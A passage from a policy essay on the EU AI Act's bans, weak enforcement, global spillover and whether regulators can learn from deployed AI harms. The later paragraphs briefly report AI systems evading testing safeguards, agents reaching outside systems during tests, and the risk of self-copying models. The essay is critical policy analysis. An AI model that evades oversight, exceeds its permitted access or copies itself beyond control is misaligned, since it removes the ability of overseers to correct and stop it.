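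Enforcement has a shorter and less impressive record. No fine under the prohibitions was publicly known after their first year, though regulators had no power to impose one for half of that year. The best-known penalties for a practice now on the list came earlier, under data protection law. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview disputed that European regulators had authority over it. The Swedish regulator had an easier target in 2021, when it fined Sweden's own police for using the service. A ban works best against someone with an office or money within the regulator's reach, so it can protect a market even when it cannot stop a foreign supplier.

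Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, who argues that governments have repeatedly delayed the Act's implementation and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. His criticism applies more to the Act's other duties than to its prohibitions, which took effect on schedule. It still matters for red lines, because a rule about how frontier models behave would have to bind those same developers.

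European bans will not automatically become global ones. Schwab and colleagues' review of earlier research describes an argument that companies can sell one model everywhere and change only the documentation for each market. When European privacy law took effect, by contrast, many companies had to rebuild how they stored and processed data, and it made no commercial sense to keep a second system with weaker protections. The counterargument is that the safety measures in Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would be expensive. Both arguments may be right, but for different rules. A company can switch off emotion recognition in European offices and still sell it elsewhere, but it cannot as easily give a model a dangerous ability in one country and remove it in another.

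### Learning from harm

European legislators drew on experience with actual companies and police trials when they wrote the bans on face scraping and live facial recognition. This supports a broader argument that deployment helps regulators. OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", the gradual release of more capable systems, partly by arguing that society needs time to adapt and that real use reveals problems laboratories miss. Regulators can then ban a harm they have observed, and they have evidence to use if the industry denies it.

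Recent diplomacy gives the argument some support. The leaders who signed the September call cited AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". Such incidents evidently helped persuade governments to speak, though not to prohibit anything. Schwab and colleagues also cite a forecast from Chatham House, a British research institute, that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where institutions already exist to build on. If that forecast is correct, the best opportunity to agree red lines has not yet arrived.

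Regulators learn from harm only if someone reports it. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but greater use and closer attention would both raise the count even if each system had become safer. Schwab and colleagues find that under the reporting rules of California and the European Union, companies have no duty to report near misses, nobody combines related incidents that are individually too small to count, and there is no way to escalate an incident because its harm would be irreversible. Many of the twenty jurisdictions they studied have the same gaps. Almost every body that evaluates AI in those twenty jurisdictions also lacks the power to act on what it finds.

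The main objection to learning by deployment is that some harms cannot be undone. A regulator can order a company to delete a face database, and a court can compensate a person whom software wrongly accused. Neither can recall a published model that helps people make biological weapons, or be sure of finding every copy of a system that has spread itself. For such cases, Guterres insists that models should not evolve faster than "the capacity to control their safety". Landmines are a poor precedent here. Their victims persuaded many governments to ban them, but each mine injured people in one place, and teams could later clear the rest.

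Testing before release can reveal some of these dangers before a system is widely used. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test, and Claude was also being tested when it broke into other organisations' systems. These events gave governments evidence before customers relied on the behaviour, but they also show that a test can cause harm when its barriers fail. Testing is unlikely to find harms that appear only when millions of people use a product, such as a gradual change in what a population believes. Governments can reasonably wait for evidence from use when they could still reverse the damage, but with self-copying systems the first convincing evidence may be a copy that nobody can switch off.
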